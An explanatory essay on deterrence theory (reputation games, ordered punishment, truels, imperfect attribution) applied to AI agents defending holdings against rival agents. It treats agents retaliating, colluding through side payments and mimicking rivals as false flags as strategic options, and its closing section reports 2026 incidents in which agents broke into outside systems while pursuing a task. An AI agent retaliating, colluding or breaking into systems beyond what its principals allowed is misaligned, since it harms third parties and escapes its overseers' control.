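The ordinary defender has to care about the future. Suppose it values each encounter at only a fraction of the one before, because it is impatient or might not be there. Kreps and Wilson work out how small that fraction can get before reputation becomes worthless, which is 3/13, or about 23%, with the numbers in the example. Below that level, an ordinary defender gives in at the first attack, and a rival holds back only if it thinks the probability that the defender is tough is above 60%, as in a single encounter. An agent that its principal shuts down after each task could easily be below that level, unless it cares about what its successors will have to defend.

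The rivals also have to interpret retaliation as a sign of toughness. Kreps and Wilson describe another equilibrium with two holdings in which even a tough defender gives in at first, because the second rival would take retaliation as evidence of weakness. They dismiss this equilibrium as not very sensible, and for people they are surely right. But it would be worth checking whether AI agents that learned their responses by playing against one another interpret retaliation this way.

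Selten's argument requires the defender's payoffs to be common knowledge, meaning that every rival knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that reputation can survive even when every rival knows that the defender is ordinary, so long as each is unsure whether the others know it. A rival may then expect the defender to retaliate against it to deter the others.

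A single rival that can attack many times changes nothing if the defender knows the rival's payoffs. If the rival might also be tough, meaning that it would gain by attacking even if retaliation were certain, then it too has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson find that the two may keep fighting even when both are almost certainly losing by it. Each loses a little in every round, but the first to give in loses the rest of the contest. Two ordinary agents can therefore end up in a damaging feud without either making a mistake.

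### Holdings that a reputation may not cover

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the holdings are all alike and rivals attack them one at a time in a fixed order. When values differ, the defender's decision to retaliate depends on the value of the holdings it still has, because it has already lost the one under attack. An agent might therefore benefit from retaliating over a nearly worthless spare server if rivals interested in its customer database are watching. But if the database is its last holding, the agent has nothing left to protect by retaliating, so a patient rival may wait until the other holdings are gone before attacking it.

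A holding that offers its rival a larger gain also weakens the protection of every holding before it. When the rivals' gains differ, the threshold, which is the minimum belief that the agent is tough needed to protect the first holding, is the product of the rivals' separate ratios. With three holdings and gains of 6, the threshold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If the last holding would bring its rival 9 instead, deterring that rival takes a stronger belief that the agent is tough, and the threshold for the first holding rises to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 32.4%.

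All this assumes that toughness is a single trait that shows equally whatever the rival attacks. That is doubtful in extended deterrence, where a defender threatens to retaliate for an attack on somebody else, as the United States did on behalf of France. Schelling thought that a country could make such a promise more believable by keeping similar ones, and that the United States had fought in Korea more to keep its word credible than to save South Korea. A sceptic would answer that fighting for one ally shows only how much the defender valued that ally. The same doubt applies to an AI agent that threatens to retaliate on behalf of its principal's business partner. The agent's permissions may strengthen that doubt, since a company is more likely to authorise an agent to defend its own systems than a partner's.

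A rival can also take a holding in pieces too small to provoke a response. Schelling compares this to a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, never doing much more than he was doing a moment before. Taken literally, the reputation models suggest that taking a holding in pieces should help the defender. A tenth of a holding is worth only 0.6 to the rival, so a 6% chance of losing 10 would be enough to deter it. More pieces also mean more future encounters in which a reputation is useful. Kreps and Wilson found that retaliation can make sense even when the holding at stake is worth less than what the defender would lose by fighting, as long as enough encounters remain.

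Slicing works in practice because small steps are ambiguous, whereas in the models every attack is unmistakable and every failure to retaliate is a concession. If an agent exceeds its share of a common server by 2%, a neighbour that ignores this reveals nothing about how it would respond if the agent deleted the neighbour's files. Ignoring the breach therefore doesn't damage the neighbour's reputation, and neither does ignoring the next 2%. If the neighbour announced a precise limit in advance, ignoring even a small breach would be a concession, but the neighbour would then have to respond to trivial breaches, some of them accidental.

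Similarly, two parties that are well protected against total destruction may feel freer to attempt minor attacks if each is confident that the other won't start an all-out exchange. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox and usually trace it to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. A common example is the fighting between India and Pakistan around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Suppose that the defender's only means of retaliation would start an exchange in which it loses 100 instead of 3. If it has 20 holdings worth 10 each, retaliating over the first might still save up to 190. Once fewer than ten other holdings remain, it would lose more by retaliating than a reputation for retaliation could save. A smaller form of retaliation can solve this problem, if the agent has one and can keep the exchange from growing.

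### When conceding is the better policy

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single concession destroys a defender's reputation for toughness, because only an ordinary defender ever concedes. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that this changes when a state with limited resources faces several challenges, because giving way in one place may be the only way to keep enough in reserve to deter attacks elsewhere.

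Suppose an agent has three holdings worth 10 each and can retaliate only once. The first rival would gain 12 by attacking, so it attacks even though it expects to lose 10 in return. The other two would gain 6 each and hold back as long as they expect retaliation. If the agent retaliates against the first rival, it can no longer threaten the others, and it loses all three holdings plus 3 in the fight, 33 in total. If it concedes the first holding, it loses 10 and can still retaliate once. Conceding helps only if the other two believe that the agent did so to keep its retaliation for them and will use it. A visible budget, such as a known limit on computing time or on the principal's money, would make that easier to believe, but it would also show rivals exactly how many attacks it takes to exhaust the agent.

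Fighting can also damage a reputation. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a dissertation on states at war, agrees that backing down makes a state look less resolute. But it finds that a state that fights and then shows signs of war-weariness can lose at least as much reputation as it gained. If a company let its agent retaliate and then complained publicly about the expense, the next threat would probably be less believable.

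### Do states really earn reputations?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether real governments behave this way. Daryl Press studied crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and found no evidence that Nazi or American decision-makers predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. They looked at its military power and how much it had at stake. Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology to reach a similar conclusion. He argued that people tend to explain an adversary's retreat by its circumstances, so one retreat seldom gives it a reputation for weakness.

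Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that interests and reputation aren't rival explanations, because leaders infer an opponent's interests partly from what it has done before. In an article for War on the Rocks, they add that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges afterwards than governments that hold firm. Barbara Walter, a political scientist who studies civil wars, has made this argument at length. She also tested it in the laboratory with an entry game much like Selten's, and players who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it. However, defenders who faced four challengers tried to build a reputation about as often at first as those who faced eight, which one would not expect from Kreps and Wilson's arithmetic.

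A critic replying in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Later research mostly finds that reputation carries over between disputes that have something in common, such as the region or the adversary. But it sometimes carries over between very different disputes. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* repeats a report that Soviet officials were impressed when Ronald Reagan stood up to striking air traffic controllers, though a labor dispute has little in common with a nuclear crisis.

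The record of past crises may also understate how well reputation deters attacks. In the example with a 10% belief, reputation prevents the first 16 attacks, so a historian would have no crisis to study until the 17th, when reputation has begun to fail. The findings of Press and Mercer are therefore strong evidence against the idea that one retreat ruins a country's reputation everywhere, but weaker evidence against the idea that reputation deters at all. Neither side's evidence settles how AI agents would judge each other, because an agent could check a complete log of past encounters, while a minister relied on memory and a briefing.

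### One policy, many copies

How a state acted in one dispute is doubtful evidence of how it will act in another. The inference is much safer when 50 copies of an agent run on the same policy, because what one copy did is good evidence of what the others would do in a similar situation.

Sharing a reputation can protect many more holdings. Suppose each of the 50 copies defends 20 holdings, and rivals think there is a 1% chance that the policy is tough. If every copy had to build its own reputation, each would have nine holdings at risk, for a total of 450 out of 1,000. If the copies share a reputation, the 1,000 holdings form one sequence, and only the last nine are at risk.

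When copies of an agent share a reputation, one failure to retaliate can expose all their other holdings. Some rivals will attack even if they expect retaliation, and a copy may fail to retaliate because of a fault or because its principal stopped it. If there are ten attacks and each independently has a 2% chance of meeting no retaliation, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. If each copy had its own reputation, a failure would expose at most that copy's other holdings.

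Rivals would have some reason not to treat one failure to retaliate as proof. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so its policy might be to retaliate most of the time. Even then, a single observation can matter a lot. If a rival thinks the policy is equally likely to retaliate against 95% of attacks or 20%, it expects retaliation with a probability of about 58%. After one concession by any copy, that falls to 24%, and after one act of retaliation it rises to 82%, well above the threshold of 60%. Such a rival will pay close attention to any news of how other people's agents respond to attacks. But companies often keep break-ins quiet, and retaliation doesn't build a reputation if no other rival learns of it.

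A rival might be able to test the defender's response before any incident occurs. If the defender runs on a model that anyone can download or rent, the rival can stage the attack privately a thousand times and count how often the model retaliates. The test is imperfect because the real agent also acts on instructions and permissions that the rival can't see, but it would still make bluffing much harder. Milgrom's point about common knowledge suggests that private tests might not eliminate bluffing completely, since each rival could remain unsure what the others had found. A published evaluation showing that the model always gives in would come much closer to the conditions of Selten's proof.

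It is also unclear what the reputation would belong to. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, separated the identity that carries a reputation from the people or firm behind it, which is how a company's good name can outlive its founders. A model can also keep its name when its weights change. After an update, rivals have to guess whether the new version still retaliates as the old one did, since the developer may have responded to the old version's retaliation by training the new one not to retaliate.

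Copies that serve different principals have a further problem, because the principal that bears the loss from retaliation may not receive the benefit. In the reputation models, a single defender bears the loss and receives all the later benefits. If each copy works for a separate company with a single account to protect, the company whose agent retaliates loses 3, and the benefit goes to other companies that use the same model. Each company would therefore prefer that another company's agent retaliate. A copy that counts only its own principal's losses will concede, and its concession will lower every rival's estimate of how likely the other copies are to retaliate.

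## What changes when several rivals can attack at once?

A defender that can severely punish any one attacker may be unable to do the same to three at once. So far the rivals have attacked one at a time, and each has faced the defender's full retaliation. If they attack together, the defender has to split its retaliation among them, and each may suffer too little to regret attacking. This can happen even when the defender knows exactly who attacked and always retaliates.

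### Safety in numbers

Suppose three rivals, A, B and C, each want a different holding, and each gains 6 units by seizing it. The defender always retaliates, but its surviving capacity can do only 10 units of harm in total, which it divides equally among the attackers.

| Rivals attacking | Harm to each | Result for each attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −4 |
| 2 | 5 | +1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | +2.7 |

A rival will hold back if it expects the other two to hold back, but will join in if it expects either of them to attack. Peace and a joint attack are therefore both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the rivals' expectations of one another.

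They don't have to be very confident. If A thinks that B and C will each attack with probability *x*, independently, its expected harm from attacking is

10 × (1 − *x* + *x*²/3)

This falls below 6 once *x* passes about 48%. With ten rivals and the same capacity, the threshold is only about 12%, so a rumour might be enough to prompt an attack. To remove the danger, the defender would need a capacity of more than 18 against three rivals and more than 60 against ten.

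*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), by the policy scholar Mark Kleiman, describes the same trap in law enforcement. Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of the penalty, so breaking it costs each of them $7.50 on average, less than obeying. Al chooses first and knows that Bob will copy him, so he breaks the rule. Both obeying is no longer an equilibrium once one player can visibly go first. Similarly, if B and C could see A attack and join in before the defender responded, A would attack.

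### Announcing an order of punishment

Kleiman's solution needs no extra capacity. The authorities announce that they will punish Al if both men break the rule. Al then obeys no matter what he expects Bob to do, and Bob obeys too because he would be the only offender.

The defender can deter all three rivals by publishing a list that ranks them A, B, C and promising to spend its whole capacity on the highest-ranked attacker. A would lose 4 by attacking, whatever the others did, so it stays out. B can work this out and sees that it would be the highest-ranked attacker, so it stays out as well, and then so does C. The defender never has to use its capacity. In principle, the same 10 would deter a hundred rivals, whereas the defender would need more than 600 if it divided the harm equally among them.

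Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022), in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, consider a tax office that can force only a few people to pay. They prove that if the office picks them at random from those who refuse, everyone paying and nobody paying are both equilibria, but if it follows an order that everyone knows, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pay.

An enforcer can work down the list in stages, concentrating on a few offenders until they comply and then using the freed capacity on the next few. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) studied this in *The dynamics of deterrence*, using game theory and simulations with random variation. They found that concentrated punishment can tip a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance with less punishment than random enforcement needs, especially if warnings come first. Raising the chance of punishment can also mean the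 enforcer punishes less, because fewer people offend. Kleiman adds that even a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect if it tips the group into compliance.

People follow this logic only partly. Chassang and colleagues ran an online game in which ten players each owed 100 points and could settle for about 90, while the experimenter could force only one of them to pay in full. When the experimenter chose at random, 44% settled. When players knew their place in the order, 51% settled, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When they also saw their place updated as others settled, 76% did. A defender with a list should therefore publish who has already backed down. AI agents might need such updates less if each can work through the whole argument and expects the others to do so too.

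The effect was smaller outside the laboratory. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) tested a staged version on 13,432 late payers of property tax in a district of Lima. The city gave the 400 people at the top of its list a deadline, usually about six weeks, and moved others up as people paid. It seized money from 533 people in the half of the experiment that used the new method and 531 in the other half. Over five months the new method brought in 9.2% more tax, or 7.5% after a correction for unusually large payments. Because people took time to respond, making sharper threats to fewer people left most taxpayers without an urgent threat at any given moment. Software agents would probably respond faster, although their principals might not.

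### When the order fails

Some rivals will attack regardless of the threat. If each rival has a 10% chance of being one of them, the second rival on the list has a 90% chance of facing the full punishment if it attacks, and the third has an 81% chance. The sixth has a 59% chance, just below the 60% threshold, so the list restrains at most the first five. The defender should put the rivals most responsive to threats at the top, because a reckless rival in first place would use up the capacity that could have restrained the others. At the bottom, a reckless rival still receives the full punishment if nobody else attacks.

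Rivals may also doubt that the defender has the capacity it claims. If A thinks there is an even chance that the defender has nothing left, it expects an attack to gain 6 and lose 5, so it attacks. Even if B is certain of the defender's strength, it will attack if it sees more than a 40% chance that A will go first and absorb the punishment. The defender therefore has to convince each rival that the rivals above it on the list believe the defender can retaliate.

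Side payments are a more serious problem. If all three attack, A loses 4 while B and C gain 6 each. B and C could each pay A 3, which would leave A with 2 and each of them with 3. The order changes which rivals are harmed, but together they still gain 18 and lose only 10. To deter a coalition that can share its winnings, the defender must be able to do more harm than the whole coalition would gain. Three agents working for one principal already form such a coalition.

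A has to trust B and C to pay. Once A has taken the punishment, B and C have no more reason to pay than the defender in the two-step game had to retaliate. A could ask for the money in advance, or all three could use software that releases it automatically after the attack. Chassang and colleagues worry less about collusion because they have thousands of taxpayers in mind, but three AI agents could negotiate quickly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion as one of the main ways groups of AI agents can go wrong.

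The defender must also want to follow its own list. After a joint attack, it may prefer to punish the rival that took the most valuable holding, or the one that is easiest to reach. If A expects this, being at the top of the list no longer deters it, so the defender needs some way to commit to following the list.

### The advantage of standing by

The three rivals discussed so far could attack only the defender. When every agent can attack every other, an agent that eliminates one opponent may help another. Game theorists study this situation with the truel, a duel among three people.

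Suppose the three marksmen hit their targets with probabilities 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They take turns firing in that order until one is left, and each may miss on purpose. The second and third marksmen each fire at the stronger of their two opponents, because they would rather be left facing the weaker one.

If the weakest deliberately misses, the middling shot fires at the perfect shot and kills him two times in three. The weakest then fires first in a duel that he wins with probability 3/7. If the middling shot misses, the perfect shot kills him, and the weakest has one chance in three of hitting the perfect shot before he dies himself. His overall chance of survival is

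2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%

If he fires at the perfect shot and hits, he has to face the middling shot's fire next, and his chance of surviving drops to 1/7. If he misses, he is where he would have been after a deliberate miss. This gives him

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 31%

Firing at the middling shot is even worse for the weakest. If he hits, the perfect shot fires next and kills him, so he can survive only if he misses. His overall chance of survival is 50/189, or about 26%. Johnson (1998), in *truels, reproduction, consistency*, gives the same two figures for a version that forbids deliberate misses.

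When the weakest stands by, the middling shot survives 38% of the time and the perfect shot only 22%. The perfect shot does worse because his skill makes him everyone's preferred target and he fires last. If he fired first, he would kill the middling shot and survive two times in three. An AI agent with a reputation as the strongest in its market might be in either position, depending on how fast it can act.

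*Truel in the Sun* (2020), a popular account of a 1997 article by Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, reports that three players who never miss and have unlimited bullets may all survive because nobody wants to fire first. A player who kills one opponent can then be shot by the other. This threat is more believable than most in deterrence theory because the remaining opponent would shoot to save itself, whether or not it cared about the victim or its own reputation.

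This peace breaks down when the players know which round is the last. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, show that when players who never miss play a fixed number of rounds, somebody always fires. The last to shoot has no retaliation to fear, and the others anticipate this. If there is more than one round, one player survives when they take turns and none survive when they fire simultaneously. Bossert and colleagues assume that each player wants as few opponents as possible to survive, which is harsher than most commercial rivalry. They also find that an agreement to hold fire can be stable in the simultaneous game, but only if someone can enforce it. AI agents that all know when their contracts end would have a last round, while an indefinite relationship would give them more reason to wait.

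### Keeping force in reserve

Treisman's argument for conceding one holding to keep a threat over the others also applies when a defender faces several rivals. Rival A knows that B and C could attack without fear once the defender had used up its force of 10, so A may attack in the hope that the defender will save that force to deter them.

Jehiel and Leduc's *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (2026) studies a government that can crack down on a protest only once. The government can punish only a limited number of people, so each protester's risk falls as the protest grows. It waits while the threat of a crackdown still discourages the next person from joining, and cracks down when the threat is about to lose that effect.

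In this model, a defender that can do more harm in retaliation may suffer more attacks. Suppose many rivals decide in turn whether to attack, and each gains 6 by attacking. The defender can strike back only once, and the harm is split equally among everyone who has attacked by then. If the defender can do 10 units of harm in total, a second attacker would expect to lose only 5, so saving the strike would not deter a second attack. The defender would therefore strike right after the first attack, and the first rival, foreseeing this, stays out. If the defender can do 20, a second attacker would expect to lose 10, a third 6.7 and a fourth 5. Saving the strike now deters the third rival, so the defender does not use it on the first two, who attack unpunished.

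This works only if the defender gains at least slightly by punishing. Jehiel and Leduc note that a government that only lost by punishing protesters would keep putting it off, so the protesters would have nothing to fear. They also find that a government able to act several times has less reason to wait, and that one that reacts slowly may fail even with large resources.

How well an AI agent can deter several rivals at once depends on what its retaliation uses up. If it retaliates by blocking a rival's access to its systems, it can block fifty more with little extra effort. If it undercuts a competitor's prices, it loses money and has less left to retaliate against the next one. If it exploits a secret flaw in widely used software, it might be able to do so only once, because the other rivals would then patch the flaw.

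### Two nuclear peers

American strategists are arguing about a similar problem. For most of the Cold War the United States planned against one nuclear equal. Russia is still an equal, and the Pentagon has projected that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2022 the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich pointed out that three powers can't each match the other two combined. If each has 1,500 warheads, for example, each faces 3,000. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission concluded that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that its existing plans to modernise its forces would not be enough.

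Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors' combined forces. Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued the same year that the existing US arsenal could deter both Russia and China. Much of the disagreement over how many warheads are needed is about targets. If 200 surviving warheads aimed at cities and industry would do more damage than either government could accept, then 400 would deter both at once, however many weapons they built. But a plan to destroy the rivals' missiles needs more warheads every time they add a silo. China has built roughly 300 new silos, and aiming two warheads at each would take 600.

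Those who favour aiming at missiles reply that doing so could limit the damage if deterrence failed. They also doubt that anyone would believe a threat to destroy cities over an attack on an ally. These are serious arguments for wanting more than the ability to retaliate. But if retaliation is the only goal, deterring two peers looks much like the shared-capacity example with far more than 10 to divide. It would become harder if a war with one country used up or destroyed most of the arsenal while the other stood by.

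### Allies and bystanders

Agents that are too weak to deter attacks alone can pool their capacity to retaliate. Suppose three defenders can each do 5 of harm, and each faces a rival that would gain 6 by attacking. None of them can deter its rival alone, but together they can do 15 of harm. If they divide this equally among the attackers, a lone attacker has a net loss of 9, and two attackers have a net loss of 1.5 each. Three attackers would still have a net gain of 1 each, but the allies could prevent this by publishing the order in which they would punish attackers.

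In an alliance, each member has to spend its own resources retaliating for attacks on other members' holdings. NATO's founding treaty gives members some discretion, committing each to take "such action as it deems necessary" after an attack on another. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1966 that members with more at stake will bear a disproportionate share of an alliance's costs, because smaller members benefit from the protection whether or not they contribute.

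Bystanders are also tempted to leave punishment to others. Suppose that punishing an attacker makes every bystander safer, which is worth 4 to each, but anyone who punishes loses 3. A single bystander would punish. With two, each would prefer that the other do it. In the equilibrium where both follow the same policy, each punishes 25% of the time, so the attacker has only a 44% chance of being punished. With five bystanders, that chance falls to about 30%. A rival deterred only by a retaliation chance of at least 60% would therefore be deterred by one bystander but not by five.

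The bystanders could solve this by choosing one of themselves in advance to punish the attacker. That works if the chosen agent gains 4 from punishing and loses 3. If it gained only 2, the others would have to reward it for punishing or penalise it for shirking, and each might prefer to leave that to the others too. *The public goods game with punishment*, an online tutorial, applies the backward induction of the two-step game to a group that contributes to a common fund, and concludes that purely self-interested players never pay to punish free riders, so nobody contributes.

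People often punish anyway, but can do it badly. In experiments by Rockenbach and Wolff, reported in *The Dose Does it*, groups tended to slide into punishment and retaliation when their most generous members punished too readily. More patient punishment helped even uncooperative groups do well. An alliance of AI agents that retaliated automatically for one another would avoid free riding, but it could easily punish too quickly. If the attacker had allies with the same arrangement, a quarrel over one spare server could involve every agent on both sides.

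## What happens when the victim cannot be sure who attacked?

An alliance that retaliates automatically has to know whom to strike, and every defender discussed so far has known. Radar can trace a missile to its launch site, but an intruder on a server may leave only somebody else's address, or no trace at all.

A defender that identifies only half of its attackers can punish at most half of them, which falls short of the 60% threshold in the running example. Doubt about the culprit also means that one rival's behaviour changes what the others can do without being punished.

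### A defender with imperfect evidence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender and *n* possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time, picked at random, gets a chance to strike. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as which systems failed, where the traffic came from and how the intruder wrote its code. One possible signal is that everything looks normal. After any other signal, the defender may retaliate against one or more suspects.

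It can go wrong in three ways:

- A false alarm is evidence of an attack when nobody attacked. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
- A detection failure is an attack after which everything looks normal. The Stuxnet worm disrupted Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people.
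- Misidentification means that the evidence points to the wrong attacker. In 1998 the Pentagon traced intrusions into its computers to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, the harm that retaliation does is set at 1, and all other payoffs are measured against it. An attacker gains *x*, which is 0.6 for the rival in the running example. The defender's payoff is *y* for punishing the guilty party and *y* − 1 for punishing an innocent one, where *y* lies between 0 and 1. Because the defender gains from punishing the guilty, perhaps by stopping an attack in progress or protecting its reputation, the model sets aside the credibility problem of the two-step game. The defender loses by punishing the innocent because, as Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018)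 explains, a mistaken strike can start a feud between parties that had been at peace. Without that loss, the defender would have no reason to wait for evidence.

Rival *i* attacks when its gain is greater than a cutoff:

cutoff = Σₛ [πᵢ(*s*) − π₀(*s*)] × *r*ᵢ(*s*)

Here πᵢ(*s*) is the probability of signal *s* if *i* attacks, π₀(*s*) is its probability if nobody attacks, and *r*ᵢ(*s*) is the chance that the defender retaliates against *i* after seeing it. Adding these products over all the signals gives how much attacking raises the rival's risk of retaliation. This sum is the *p* − *r* of the first section, broken down by signal. A log entry that is just as likely when nobody attacks as when *i* does adds nothing to the cutoff, however strongly the defender reacts to it.

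The defender retaliates against *i* when

*y* > 1 − βᵢ(*s*)

where βᵢ(*s*) is the probability that *i* is guilty, given the signal. In words, the benefit of punishing has to exceed the probability of innocence. A defender with a *y* of 0.3 has to be more than 70% sure. By Bayes' rule, βᵢ(*s*) is the probability that *i* attacked and produced the signal, divided by the total probability of the signal from any cause. It therefore depends on how often each rival tends to attack as well as on the forensic evidence.

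### Two rivals and one alarm

The simplest interesting case has two rivals, A and B, and an alarm that sounds after every attack and at no other time, but does not indicate who attacked. The rivals don't know the defender's *y* and consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so a rival's risk of retaliation equals its share of suspicion.

| Attack rates, A to B | Suspicion of A | Suspicion of B | B attacks if its gain is above |
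|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 |

The last column uses the scale of the running example, in which retaliation takes 10 from its target. Two rivals that each stand to gain 6 will both attack, because each expects to lose only 5. Either would hold back if the defender could identify it as the attacker, because it would then expect to lose the full 10.

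When A attacks three times as often as B, the defender's suspicion of B falls to 25%, and so does B's risk of retaliation. B can now profit from attacks that were previously too risky. As B attacks more, it draws some suspicion away from A, so A is more willing to attack than it would otherwise have been.

Suppose each rival's gain from its next opportunity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. In equilibrium, each attacks when its gain exceeds a cutoff of 5, which happens at 58% of its opportunities. Then A finds richer targets, and its gains range from 0 to 24. A is now more likely to be the culprit, so in the new equilibrium its cutoff rises to about 5.5 and B's falls to about 4.5. A attacks at 77% of its opportunities and B at 63%, even though B's own prospects have not changed.

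If a defender blamed A for every attack, B could attack freely. Wolitzky similarly argues in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that if the United States retaliates against Russia and China for every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran can attack freely.

Suspicion depends on the rivals' relative attack rates, so it doesn't cause a spiral in which everyone attacks because everyone else does. If A and B both double their rates, each is still 50% suspect and faces the same risk of retaliation as before. A spiral could happen among the three rivals that shared a fixed punishment, because each extra attacker reduced the harm to the others. Baliga and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique by imagining a second one with more attacks and considering the rival whose attack rate rises by the largest proportion. That rival would be at least as suspect as in the first equilibrium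 and would face at least as much retaliation, so it would have no reason to attack more.

The equilibrium may be unique but still bad. If ten rivals attack equally often and the defender has the same uninformative alarm, each rival has only a 10% chance of being the attacker, and an attack is worth the risk for any gain above 1. The defender would retaliate once per attack on average, and nine out of ten of its strikes would hit an innocent party.

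### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues find that more information about attackers sometimes encourages attacks, even when there is only one rival.

In their example, the rival's gain from attacking is a third of what it would lose to retaliation, and the defender's *y* is 0.5, so the defender must be at least 50% sure of an attack before it retaliates. Its only evidence is suspicious traffic, which appears after 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when nobody has attacked. In equilibrium, the rival attacks a quarter of the time, so the probability that suspicious traffic came from an attack is exactly 50%, and the defender retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees such traffic.

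The defender then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this rival uses. It finds the snippet after 25% of attacks, while another 50% show only the suspicious traffic. When the traffic appears without the snippet, the probability of an attack is now 40% instead of 50%, so the defender no longer wants to retaliate. The rival then faces only the 25% risk that the defender finds the snippet. This is less than its gain of one third, so it attacks more often. The attack rate settles at one third, where traffic without the snippet again indicates a 50% chance of an attack.

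The defender's retaliation does become more accurate, so the defender could still benefit from knowing about the snippet if each attack does little damage. If attacks are very damaging, it would have been better off not knowing.

Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender can't tell who made them. In another example, A attacks at 80% of its opportunities and B at 50%, and the defender must be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. It misses a third of each rival's attacks. One kind of evidence usually points to A, and another kind can come only from B. A better detector then catches the attacks by A that the defender used to miss, but they look just like B's.

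When the detector never misses an attack by A, evidence that used to prove B's guilt makes it only 38% likely. The defender therefore stops retaliating against B, and B attacks at every opportunity. B's frequent attacks also weaken the evidence against A, lowering the probability that A is guilty from 76% to 62%. The defender then stops retaliating against A as well, so both rivals attack whenever they can.

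Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model. Better detection also strengthens it, provided that the newly detected attacks are no harder to attribute than the rest. Missing an attack completely is better for deterrence than detecting it and suspecting the wrong rival. A company that buys a tool to flag more intrusions by AI agents would therefore want to know how often the tool can also identify the agent responsible.

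Giving an agent a new way to retaliate can weaken deterrence. An agent that can either ban a rival permanently or suspend it for an hour will tend to choose the suspension when it is unsure who attacked, since a mistaken suspension is easier to undo. If the agent would have risked the ban when that was its only option, the rival now has less to fear. The milder threat in Schelling's electrified bumper example worked because nobody believed the harsher one, whereas the defender in this model was already willing to carry out the harsher threat.

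### Which rival should the defender threaten?

The defender in these examples decides what to do after seeing the evidence. If it could commit to a policy in advance, it would also take into account the attacks the policy prevents. Baliga and colleagues show that the best such policy reduces attacks by every rival but doesn't involve retaliating more after every signal.

In one example, a defender that hasn't committed to a policy retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is weak or strong, and its rival attacks at every opportunity. The defender does best by committing to ignore weak evidence and to retaliate three times out of four after strong evidence. The rival then attacks only when it has an unusually large amount to gain.

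Ignoring weak evidence makes sense because a larger share of alarms are false when attacks are rare. Take an agent whose alarm sounds in 90% of attacks and 2% of harmless encounters. If 1% of its encounters are attacks, 31% of its alarms are genuine. If a tougher policy cuts attacks to 0.1% of encounters, only about 4% are genuine, and an agent that still punished after every alarm would nearly always be wrong.

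For a given rival and signal, the deterrent value of a tougher threat is the product of three quantities: the likelihood that the rival's gain lies close to its cutoff, the amount by which an attack from that rival makes the signal more likely, and the damage the attack would do. The product does not include how often the rival attacks. If A typically gains 30 by attacking, raising its risk of losing 10 will change nothing. If B typically gains between 5 and 6, raising its risk of the same loss from 50% to 60% would prevent nearly all its attacks. The tougher threat should therefore target B, which is easier to deter, even if A carries out most of the attacks. Baliga and colleagues criticise the American cyber strategy of 2018 on these grounds for concentrating on Russia and China.

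They are also wary of Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. The equivalent among AI agents would be to punish whoever owns the account or server an attack came from. That would give owners a reason to secure their accounts, but an address is weak evidence of guilt, and a clever attacker can choose which address the victim sees.

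### False flags

A false flag is an attack made to look like someone else's. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence carried one out at the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, attacking the games' computers through North Korean internet addresses.

Baliga and colleagues extend their model to let one attacker mimic others. The attacker prefers to mimic aggressive rivals, because the defender already suspects them. It also prefers rivals whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. The evidence nearly always points to such a rival when it attacks, so the defender finds evidence against it convincing.

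AI agents may be easier to mimic than states are. Anyone who can run the same model as a rival can produce attacks that look much like the rival's, and an agent could copy a rival's tools and phrasing after seeing them once. An attacker would do best to imitate an agent with a distinctive style and a bad record.

If the defender strikes the wrong agent, that agent may strike back, and the dispute can spread. Baliga and colleagues raise the possibility that poor attribution could also contain the dispute, because a victim that can't tell who struck it may not retaliate at all. They leave this question for future research because attackers and defenders have separate roles in their model.

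### Two intrusions in 2026

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems while looking for answers to a task, and the victims had difficulty identifying the attacker. Neither break-in was retaliation, so the incidents are evidence about attribution but not about how agents respond to threats.

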